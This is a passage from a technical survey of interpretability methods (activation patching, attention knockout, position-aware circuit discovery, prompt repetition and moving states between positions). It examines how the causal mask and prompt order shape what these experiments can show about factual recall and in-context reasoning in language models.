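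States from the middle stage could carry a relation into another prompt. When the researchers copied the last position's states up to a layer between 9 and 17, the model applied the copied relation to the new subject in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the relation. Copying more layers usually transferred the source prompt's answer as well.

Wang and colleagues also tried two relation-first templates, "Tell me that the <relation> of <subject> is" and "If I want to know the <relation> of <subject>, the answer is". The relation's effect still appeared at lower layers than the subject's, but the gap was smaller. A figure caption contradicts the text by describing the three stages as obvious here too. They suspect a bias towards certain positions. Alternatively, the subject state may have already combined the subject and relation, so that a single transfer brought both to the last position.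 The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The new templates also moved the subject much closer to the end of the prompt, which could itself have changed the layers at which the effects appeared.

### Patching the subject between two relations

A more direct test would use these prompts:

- Source prompt: "The language of France is"
- Target prompt: "The capital of France is"

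When the relation comes before the subject, an experimenter could take the state at "France" from "The language of France is" and patch only that state into "The capital of France is". If the model then answered "French" instead of "Paris", the state must have carried the relation. If the subject came first, the patch would have no effect, because the state at "France" can't depend on later words and would be the same in both prompts.

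*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a similar experiment that leaves this question open. It patched the activations at the country's name between prompts that asked for the same relation, such as "The capital of France is". In the lower and middle layers, this transferred the source's answer in 90% to 100% of cases, while patching the last position did so in only about 2.4%. The pattern reversed in the top layers. Patching the country's name in the lowest layers is almost certain to work, because only the country differs between the prompts. In higher layers, a state from a prompt about Japan could lead to "Tokyo" because it represents Japan or because it already represents Tokyo as the requested capital. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because both prompts ask for a capital.

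Agarwal did vary the relation at the last position. In all four models tested, patching there could change the relation 10 to 16 layers before it could change the country. The relation can therefore reach the last position well before the subject's answer does, but this result does not show what the subject state contains.

### A year before the subject

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, found that a subject state can combine the subject with something stated earlier. They studied facts that change over time, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is "Real Madrid". When the year, which they call a temporal anchor, is 2020, the answer is "Juventus". They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and placed five worked examples before each prompt, none of which shared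 its year, subject or relation.

Information about the year reached the answer by two routes. Blocking the subject's attention to the year in the lower and middle layers hurt the prediction, as did blocking the last position's attention to the year from the middle layers upward. Blocking the relation's tokens from attending to the year had little effect.

To examine the route through the subject, Niwa and colleagues patched the state at the last subject token from one prompt into another that differed only in the year. The patch raised the logit of the source year's answer, lowered that of the target year's answer, and hardly affected answers for other years. They also used other subjects to estimate a general shift for each year. Adding that shift produced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of the patch's effect was specific to the combination of subject and year.

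The relation still comes after the subject in these prompts, so the state at "Ronaldo" can represent Ronaldo as of 2010 but cannot depend on the later request for his team. The relation seems to determine which part of this state the model uses. Changing the relation changed which attention heads at the last position attended to the subject. Removing what the most relation-sensitive heads read from the subject changed the model's top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for similar heads chosen at random.

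On the direct route, the last position attends to the year itself. Niwa and colleagues recovered 37% to 49% of the logit difference between the two answers by transferring only this signal between runs. Nearly all of the recovery disappeared when they held the feed-forward blocks at the last position fixed, so those blocks must use the year to raise one answer's logit relative to the other's.

The effects of the two routes roughly add up, since the gains from opening each route alone summed to within 7% of the gain from opening both. The subject route's share of the combined gain depended on the relation. It was 64% to 75% for questions about a political or other position someone held, and 20% to 46% for questions about sports teams.

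In every prompt, the year comes first, then the subject, then the relation. The subject route depends on this order. In "Cristiano Ronaldo in 2010 played for", the subject comes before the year, so its states would be the same for every year and patching them between years would have no effect. The direct route would still be possible, and the relation's tokens might contribute more. Niwa and colleagues acknowledge this restriction. They did not vary the order because the alternatives in English change the construction or sound unusual, which could affect the model for other reasons. They suggest testing a language in which both orders are natural.

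### The same site without a causal mask

Masked diffusion models can be used to test whether the causal mask causes the early site. It plausibly does, because in a causal model the last token of a name is the only one of its tokens that can attend to the whole name. Geva and colleagues found that GPT-2 usually kept its prediction when the last position could attend to the last subject token and no other part of the subject. When they blocked attention to that token and allowed attention to another subject token, the probability of the answer typically fell by 50% to 100%.

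Park and Jo found an early site at the last subject token in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, again mainly in the feed-forward blocks of the lower and middle layers. In these models, every token of a name can attend to all the others and to the relation after it, so the finding suggests that the causal mask does not fully explain the last subject token's special role. Park and Jo appended eight mask tokens to each prompt and measured the probability of the answer at the first one. Two other methods, one based on gradients and one on switching off feed-forward blocks, gave the same location.

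The effect was weaker and less concentrated than in autoregressive models of the same size. The next table shows the largest share of the lost probability that restoration at this site recovered. It groups facts by each model's confidence before noise was added, because recovery tends to be stronger when confidence is higher.

| Probability of the right answer without noise | Llama 3 8B | LLaDA 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Dream 7B |
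|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71% | 21% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 76% | 19% | 66% | 41% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

The diffusion model had the lower peak in all nine confidence groups for both pairs. Lower confidence therefore cannot explain the difference.

Park and Jo repeated the tracing in three more pairs of models, one of which used a later version of LLaDA as the diffusion model. The strongest effect was at the last subject token in five of the six models. In the sixth, DiffuGPT, a small diffusion model made from GPT-2 medium, it was at the first subject token. Edits to DiffuGPT still worked best at the last subject token, succeeding 91% of the time compared with 62% at the first. For the later LLaDA, the rates were 95% and 68%, and edits at the token just after the subject succeeded only 41% of the time.

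The early site therefore does not require a causal mask. Dream and DiffuGPT could have inherited the site from the autoregressive models whose weights they started with, but LLaDA was trained from scratch. Something about language or training in general may favour the end of a name. For example, "le" identifies the Space Needle only together with the tokens before it, and names are often followed by text that depends on them. The tracing does not test these guesses.

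The mask may still make the site sharper. Without it, other positions can also contribute, which would produce the weaker and more diffuse pattern that Park and Jo observed. But as in the reading tests, Dream's further training could also explain some of its difference from Qwen2.5.

The causal mask fully explains why the early site in a subject-first prompt cannot depend on the relation in Llama or Qwen. In LLaDA and Dream it can, so the same location may hold different information. Park and Jo added noise only to the subject and kept the relation unchanged, so their heat maps cannot show whether it does. One test would be to patch the state at "le", the last token of the subject, between "The Space Needle is in downtown" and "The Space Needle was designed by", with the same number of mask tokens after each. The effect must be zero in Llama. In LLaDA, a shift in the answer towards the source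 prompt's relation would show that the subject state contains information from the words after it.

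## Experimental designs that deal with the asymmetry

A patch can show how a question affects the states at the facts only if the question comes before the facts. But changing the order also changes positions and distances, which confounds the comparison. Researchers have five main ways to handle this: matching the two orders closely, blocking a route between positions, patching a single route, repeating the text, or copying a state to a position it could not normally reach.

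### Matched prompts in both orders

The experimenter first decides which part of the prompt should differ between the source and target runs, since patching any position before the first difference always has zero effect. Running the same comparison with the prompt in both orders then shows which results depend on the order. Sen Sharma and colleagues did this with their lists and found that the query patch worked well only when the question came last.

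Moving the question also moves the facts. In the prompt about the cup and the hat, the facts start at position 1 when the question comes last and at position 7 when it comes first. A neutral sentence with as many tokens as the question can fill the gap:

- Question-last order: "This is a simple task. The cup is red and the hat is blue. What color is the cup? Answer:"
- Question-first order: "What color is the cup? The cup is red and the hat is blue. This is a simple task. Answer:"

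If every word and punctuation mark is one token, both prompts have 24 tokens and "red" is at position 10 in each. If the question in the source prompt is about the hat instead, the runs first differ at position 21 in the question-last order and at position 5 in the question-first order. Patching the state at "red" therefore cannot have any effect in the question-last order but may have one in the question-first order.

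This comparison keeps the words and the facts' positions the same, but it necessarily changes the distance between the question and the answer. The word "cup" in the question is 3 tokens before the final colon in one order and 19 in the other. An attention head that favours nearby tokens might attend less to the question when it comes first, whatever the model computes at the facts. Adding 16 tokens of filler before "Answer:" in the question-last order would test this. If the result barely changes, distance alone probably does not explain the difference between the orders.

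### Attention knockout

Attention knockout tests whether the model's output depends on attention from a later position to an earlier one. The experimenter chooses the later positions $i$, the earlier positions $j$ and a range of layers, sets the mask term $m_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ for every head in those layers, and measures how much worse the model does. In their experiments on factual recall, Geva and colleagues blocked several neighbouring layers at once because the information might already have moved from the earlier position to the later one in a lower layer.

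Setting $m_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ blocks attention before the softmax, so the remaining weights still add up to 1. Some programs instead set the attention weight to zero after the softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged, so they add up to less than 1. An appendix to *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) shows that the two methods agree once the remaining weights are rescaled.

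*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) compares the errors that the two methods introduce. Let $M$ be the total weight on the positions that remain, $\mu_S$ the weighted average of their value vectors, and $\mu_T$ the same average for the blocked positions. The head's normal mixture is $M\mu_S + (1-M)\mu_T$, so the changes are

$$\text{after the softmax:}\;\; -(1-M)\,\mu_T \qquad\qquad \text{before the softmax:}\;\; (1-M)\,(\mu_S - \mu_T)$$

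If the attention-weighted average of the blocked values is similar to that of the remaining values, blocking before the softmax hardly changes the output, even when the blocked positions had received most of the attention. Zeroing the attention weights after the softmax also removes whatever the blocked values have in common with the others, so it can disrupt the output even when the blocked positions held nothing distinctive. If the two averages point in opposite directions, blocking before the softmax causes the larger change. Papers should therefore report which method they used.

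A one-week project in 2023 by cozyfractal and a collaborator shows what such damage can look like. They used GPT-2 small and the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". For each pair of positions, they zeroed the attention after the softmax, then listed the ten links with the largest effect on the logit difference. Most of the links expected from earlier research appeared, including the one from "Mary" to the last position. The list also included links from "When" and "Mary" to "and", which they could not explain. They suspected that the intervention had broken something, because "and" has only two earlier tokens to attend to.

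They then replaced the information passing along each link with information from the prompt "When Felix and Sarah went to the store, Diego gave a book to". The odd links disappeared, which they took as a sign that damage had produced them. This is weak evidence for the link from "When", because both prompts begin with that word. Its keys and values are therefore the same in both runs, and a patch that replaces only those cannot have an effect. The disappearance of an odd link from "and" to "John" is more informative, because the state at "and" can differ between the prompts.

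A knockout can also leave open an indirect route through a token in between, as it could in the experiments on facts. Blocking that token as well closes the route, but it also makes the run less like a normal one.

The effect could also come from a position in the prompt rather than from the words there. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) checked for this in models told to rely on either an image or a text. Blocking the route from the image and text to the words saying which one to use did serious harm, while blocking the route to the words about output format did little. The result was the same when the two groups of words swapped places, and when a longer general instruction came before or between them.

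### Patching one connection at a time

A knockout removes all the information one position receives from another. A connection patch replaces that information with what the position would have received in another run, while other positions still receive the original. Automatic methods score many such connections and keep the most important ones. These form a *circuit*, a small part of the network that can do the task on its own.

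Most of these methods add up a connection's scores over all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, keep the positions separate. For a head at position $t$ that reads from position $t'$, they estimate the effect of a patch as

$$\text{score} \approx (z_t^{*} - z_t) \cdot \frac{\partial LD}{\partial z_t}$$

where $z_t$ is the head's normal output and $z_t^{*}$ is its output after one of three changes:

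- For the value link, they replace the value vector at $t'$. The attention weights stay the same, so this tests what the head copies.
- For the key link, they replace the key vector at $t'$. This changes how strongly the head attends to that position.
- For the query link, they replace the query vector at $t$, but only in its score for $t'$. This tests what the reading position looks for there.

Separating the query, key and value links is useful for studying prompt order. For example, one run can ask about the cup and the other about the hat, with scores measured for the links from "red" to the last position. When the question comes last, the key and value at "red" are the same in both runs, so those two links must score exactly zero, and only the query link can show an effect of the question. When the question comes first, all three links can show an effect. A large key or value score would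 then mean that the question had changed what later positions can read from "red", as a match flag would.

Summing scores over positions loses this information and can also distort the ranking of links. Suppose one link scores 5 at the second name in a sentence and −4.5 at the last position. Its total is 0.5, so it looks unimportant. A link that scores 0.4 at each of 14 positions totals 5.6, so it ranks above a link that scores 5 at one position and 0 elsewhere.

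Haklay and colleagues measured both problems in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary. They ranked the connections with and without cancellation between positions and compared the top 1% of each ranking. The two lists differed in 17.1% of their entries, compared with 3.9% for lists made with the same method on different subsets of the data. The figures for the second problem, overrating weak but widespread links, were 17.5% and 3.6%. On another task, completing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, position-aware circuits needed far fewer connections than circuits that ignore position to reproduce the model's behavior about as well.

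Real prompts vary in length, so Haklay and colleagues divide them into labelled spans, such as "subject", and add up the scores within each span. This lets them treat "War" and "Black Plague" as the same position. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, because changing their order reverses the direction of the links between them. Question-first and question-last prompts therefore need separate circuits.

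Two circuits that look different may still do the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the tokens were. Connections found only with one group of tokens also helped with the others, although the circuits had looked specialised for common or rare tokens. A shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. They recommend testing each circuit on the other conditions before concluding that the mechanisms differ. This advice seems sound for prompt order too, though they did not study token positions. Because the connections can't be carried over to the reversed prompt, an experiment would have to transfer vectors instead, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did when they patched queries from one order into the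 other.

Scoring connections separately also assumes that their effects roughly add up. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) found that the states in which a model summarises an instruction interact, so their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. Patching a few important connections together is a useful check on this assumption.

The same kind of patch works on groups of tokens. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared questions like "What is the capital of Spain?" with versions containing "not". They aligned the tokens around the added word and replaced only the part of the attention output that one group passed to another. In Gemma 3 12B, the direct route from "not" to the end of the prompt had an effect of 1.3%. The larger effects ran from "not" to the words "the capital of" in layers 8 to 11, and from those words and other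 tokens to the end in layers 22 to 25.

This route depends on word order, since the tokens in "the capital of" can attend to "not" only if they come after it. In "The capital of Spain is not", those tokens would have identical states with and without the negation, so the model would have to use another route.

Yoon and colleagues also separated the effect of attention weights from that of value vectors. "Spain" comes after "not" too, so its value vector could have changed, but most of its effect on the answer came from the last position attending less to it.

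### Links among few-shot examples

A few-shot prompt, such as "France Paris, Canada Ottawa, Japan", gives a model worked examples before the case it has to solve. Tokens in each example can attend to the examples before it, but the model might still process each example separately and combine them only at the end. Connection patching can test whether it does.

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, studied five such tasks in Gemma 2 2B. To remove a link from position A to position B, they replaced the keys and values at A in every layer and head with those from a prompt of random words, but only when computing attention at B.

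They first kept only the links the model would need if it processed each example separately. These run from each example's input to its output ("France" to "Paris"), from each output to the end of the prompt, and from the final input to the end. With all other links removed, the model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on the other two, naming capitals and capitalising words. They then added links between the examples, from one input to the next and from one output to later ones, which brought every task to at least 90% when the prompt had ten examples.

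Bakalova and colleagues then tested what information the links carry. Accuracy did not fall when the links from the outputs to the end carried information from other correct country-capital pairs, but the model failed when the pairs were mismatched, such as France and London. So these links carry the relation between the two words rather than the words themselves. The exception was a task on athletes and their sports, where mismatched pairs did little harm. The links between examples mostly carried the type of word expected, such as a city.

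The links between examples mattered most when some examples were ambiguous. In a past-tense task, a verb like "put" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word". With seven such verbs among ten examples, the full model was still 95% accurate, but the accuracy of the circuit that processes each example separately fell from its usual 93% to 56%. A larger set of links between examples and separators raised accuracy to 89.9%.

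In a further patch, the researchers replaced the vectors that the end of the prompt receives from the unambiguous examples with vectors from a prompt in which every example was unambiguous. Accuracy dropped sharply, even though the new vectors also came from correct past-tense examples. The unambiguous examples evidently help resolve the ambiguity because their vectors incorporate information from the ambiguous ones and change accordingly.

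The model can make this adjustment only in later examples. If the three unambiguous verbs came first, changing the seven ambiguous ones would not affect their states. Moving the unambiguous examples to the front would therefore test how much the model needs this mechanism.

If a circuit works on its own, its links are enough for the task, but the model may not normally rely on them. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), restoring the keys and values in one attention layer brought a model trained on a copying task back to full accuracy, although the model mainly used a feed-forward block for that task.

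A null result can be just as misleading when the information is spread across many positions. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports that a probe could identify a few-shot task with 100% accuracy, but patching a single position never transferred the task to another prompt. Transfer required patching nearly all the positions together.

### Repeating the text

If a prompt contains the same text twice, tokens in the second copy can attend to everything in the first. The state at the second occurrence of an early word can therefore depend on the words that followed its first occurrence, without any change to the causal mask.

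*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) used this to improve text embeddings, which are single vectors that represent the meaning of a whole text. One way to make an embedding is to average the top-layer states over all positions. Two sentences that begin "She loves summer" have identical states for those three words, even if one continues "but dislikes the heat" and the other "for the warm evenings". Averaging can therefore make the sentences look too similar.

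"Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings" tests whether giving a model the same sentence twice lets the states of early tokens reflect later ones. The test sentences had the same beginning but different endings, and only the states for the beginning of the second copy were averaged. In Mistral 7B, these averages were usually closer for two sentences whose endings meant the same than for two whose endings did not. The beginnings were identical, so the difference had to come from the endings. On a standard collection of embedding tests, repetition improved results by more than 9% without further training and by about 0.7% after it.

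*Just read twice* (2024) applied the idea of repeating the text to recurrent models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention to access earlier tokens. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) used repetition to label individual words. After fine-tuning, each extra copy helped further.

Repeating the whole prompt can also improve ordinary answers. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* tested seven commercial models that were told not to reason first. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. In one task, the model saw a list of 50 names and then had to give the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.33% to 97.33%, probably because the second copy of the list came after the question. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition significantly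 improved accuracy in only 5 of 28 comparisons and significantly reduced it in one.

Results for newer small models are mixed. In one comparison in *PARTREP* (2026), full repetition lowered a Qwen 2.5 model's score from 62.5 to 60.3 and a Gemma 4 model's from 74.0 to 72.9, but raised a Llama 3.2 model's from 54.1 to 54.8.

When a prompt is repeated, patching must treat the two copies of each token as separate positions. Take the prompt "The cup is red and the hat is blue. What color is the cup?", written twice and followed by "Answer:". "Red" appears at positions 4 and 20. If the question in the source run is about the hat instead, the runs first differ at position 15. Patching position 4 is then guaranteed to have no effect, because its activations are the same in both runs, while patching position 20 can have one. Averaging the score over both copies of "red" would combine the guaranteed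 zero with any effect at position 20.

If the facts differ between the runs instead, patching one copy leaves the original fact in the other. The model may then still use the unpatched copy, which would make the patched one look unimportant. It is best to patch each copy separately and then both together.

*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) points out that when a word is repeated, a head that matches by content alone may not find the right occurrence to copy from, so the model may need information about position. Two mentions of a word can also have different roles. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) patched the two mentions of the repeated name in sentences like the one about John and Mary at different stages of training. Replacing the state at the second mention helped at an early stage, when the model did worse than chance, but did harm in the fully trained model. Patches at the first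 mention showed no such reversal.

Repetition also adds positions, which the model can use for extra computation. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated both the image and the question in prompts for models that process images. The average score rose in all 12 models, by up to 1.7 points. In six of the models, they then let the second copy of the image attend to everything before it, and blocked the answer position from attending to anything except that copy and the cue "Answer:". The models kept 81% to 103% of the accuracy they normally gained from seeing the image and question.

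In MiniCPM-o 4.5, the normal prompt raised accuracy by 39.4 points over the cue alone, and replacing the second copy with a white image still gave a gain of 35.8 points. Almost all of the gain disappeared when Zhang and colleagues stopped the added blocks from reading the earlier text and image. The model had evidently used the white image to store information about the real image and the question.

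An experiment on repetition therefore needs a control with neutral filler of the same length. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* used a row of periods as filler and found no improvement. But in the image experiment, a row of dots could store useful information in two of the six models and a row of spaces could in five, so a single kind of filler may not be enough.

### Moving a state to another position

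Most patching experiments copy a state into the same position and layer it came from. *Patchscopes* (2024) describes a more general setup, in which the source and target each have their own prompt, position, model and layer. For example, a researcher can copy a state into an unrelated prompt designed to make the model put the state's content into words. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) uses a similar setup for a transformer that runs the same layers several times, and varies the example, position or pass.

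A researcher can copy a state from a later position into an earlier one. The causal mask does not prevent this, because the researcher, not the model, moves the information. A successful patch shows that the model could use the information at the earlier position, but not that the information gets there in a normal run.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, did this with chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes before its answer. The model solved a school maths problem step by step in the source run and had to answer the same problem immediately in the target run. The researchers copied the state at one token of the written reasoning into the last position of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer.

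Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems directly and 84.6% with written reasoning. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer. This figure is high because the researchers tried every token of the reasoning in about half of the layers, which allows nearly 3,000 attempts for a chain of 180 tokens. Averaged over groups of layers, the success rate of a single patch was 20% to 31%. When the researchers replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of those patches still worked, so disturbing the direct answer is sometimes enough to produce the right one.

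The patched model also often wrote out some reasoning before answering, so a copied state may help by starting this reasoning, without containing the solution. The results by position fit this explanation, since states from the first quarter of the chain worked 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter. The early states can't depend on calculations that the model writes down later. They might contain results that the model has already worked out internally, or they might just lead the patched model to reason in steps.

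In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a follow-up on 25 tasks, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) found that an average of 17% of the states worked in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. For each question, they combined the successful and failed states into a single direction and turned the last state of the direct prompt towards it. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it reached with written reasoning. But sorting the states into successes and failures requires knowing the right answer, so the model could not reach this accuracy by itself. Using an average direction for each task, which carries less information about any one answer, left accuracy at 46%.

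A different experiment moves a state to a lower layer at the same position. The state still depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the move adds no information from later text. The layers in between then run again on what the model has already computed. If the answer improves, the information may normally become available only above the layers that could use it.

| Where the copied state goes | Could its content get there in a normal run? |
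|---|---|
| Same position and layer | Yes, if the target had the source's prompt |
| Later position, higher layer | Possibly, through attention |
| Earlier position | No, if it depends on tokens after that position |
| Same position, lower layer | Not if it takes the layers in between to compute it |

If a patch changes both the position and the layer, either change could explain a success, so it helps to test them separately. A moved state may also carry traces of its old position. GPT-2, for instance, adds a position vector to each embedding, and the patch moves this along with the rest of the state.

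### A plan for the cup and the hat

The matched prompts about the cup and the hat can show how several of these designs work together to test whether the model marks the requested color while reading the facts or compares the facts with the question at the end.

1. Write a few hundred prompts with different objects and colors. Vary which object comes first, and keep the prompts that the model answers correctly in both orders. In each pair, the target run asks about the cup and the source run about the hat.
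2. In the question-last order, patch the states at all the fact positions, in every layer. The effect must be zero. If it is larger than rounding error, look for misaligned tokens or a leak before going on.
3. Make the same patch in the question-first order. This has exactly the same effect as letting only the facts read the question about the hat.
4. Still in the question-first order, restore the facts and let only the positions after them read the question about the hat. To do this, replace the question's keys and values for those readers alone.
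5. In a separate run, block the facts from reading the question at all, before the softmax.

The two explanations predict different answers in the question-first order:

| Change to the run that asks about the cup | If the model marks the color | If it compares at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fact states come from the hat run | "blue" | "red" |
| Only later positions read the hat question | "red" | "blue" |
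| Facts cannot read the question | Accuracy falls | "red" |

A model that does both should give a mixture of these answers, and the logit difference would show which effect is stronger.

6. In the question-last order, add a second copy of the facts after the question, and patch only that copy between the cup and hat runs. If the answer changes to "blue", the model also uses marks when it meets the facts a second time. Replace the second copy with filler of the same length to see how much the repetition itself helps.
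7. Take the fact states from a question-first run about the cup and put them into a question-last run about the hat. The filler sentence keeps the positions the same. A shift from "blue" towards "red" would mean that the model can follow a mark it could not have made in that order. As a control, use fact states from a prompt that begins with an irrelevant question of the same length, such as "What day is it today?".
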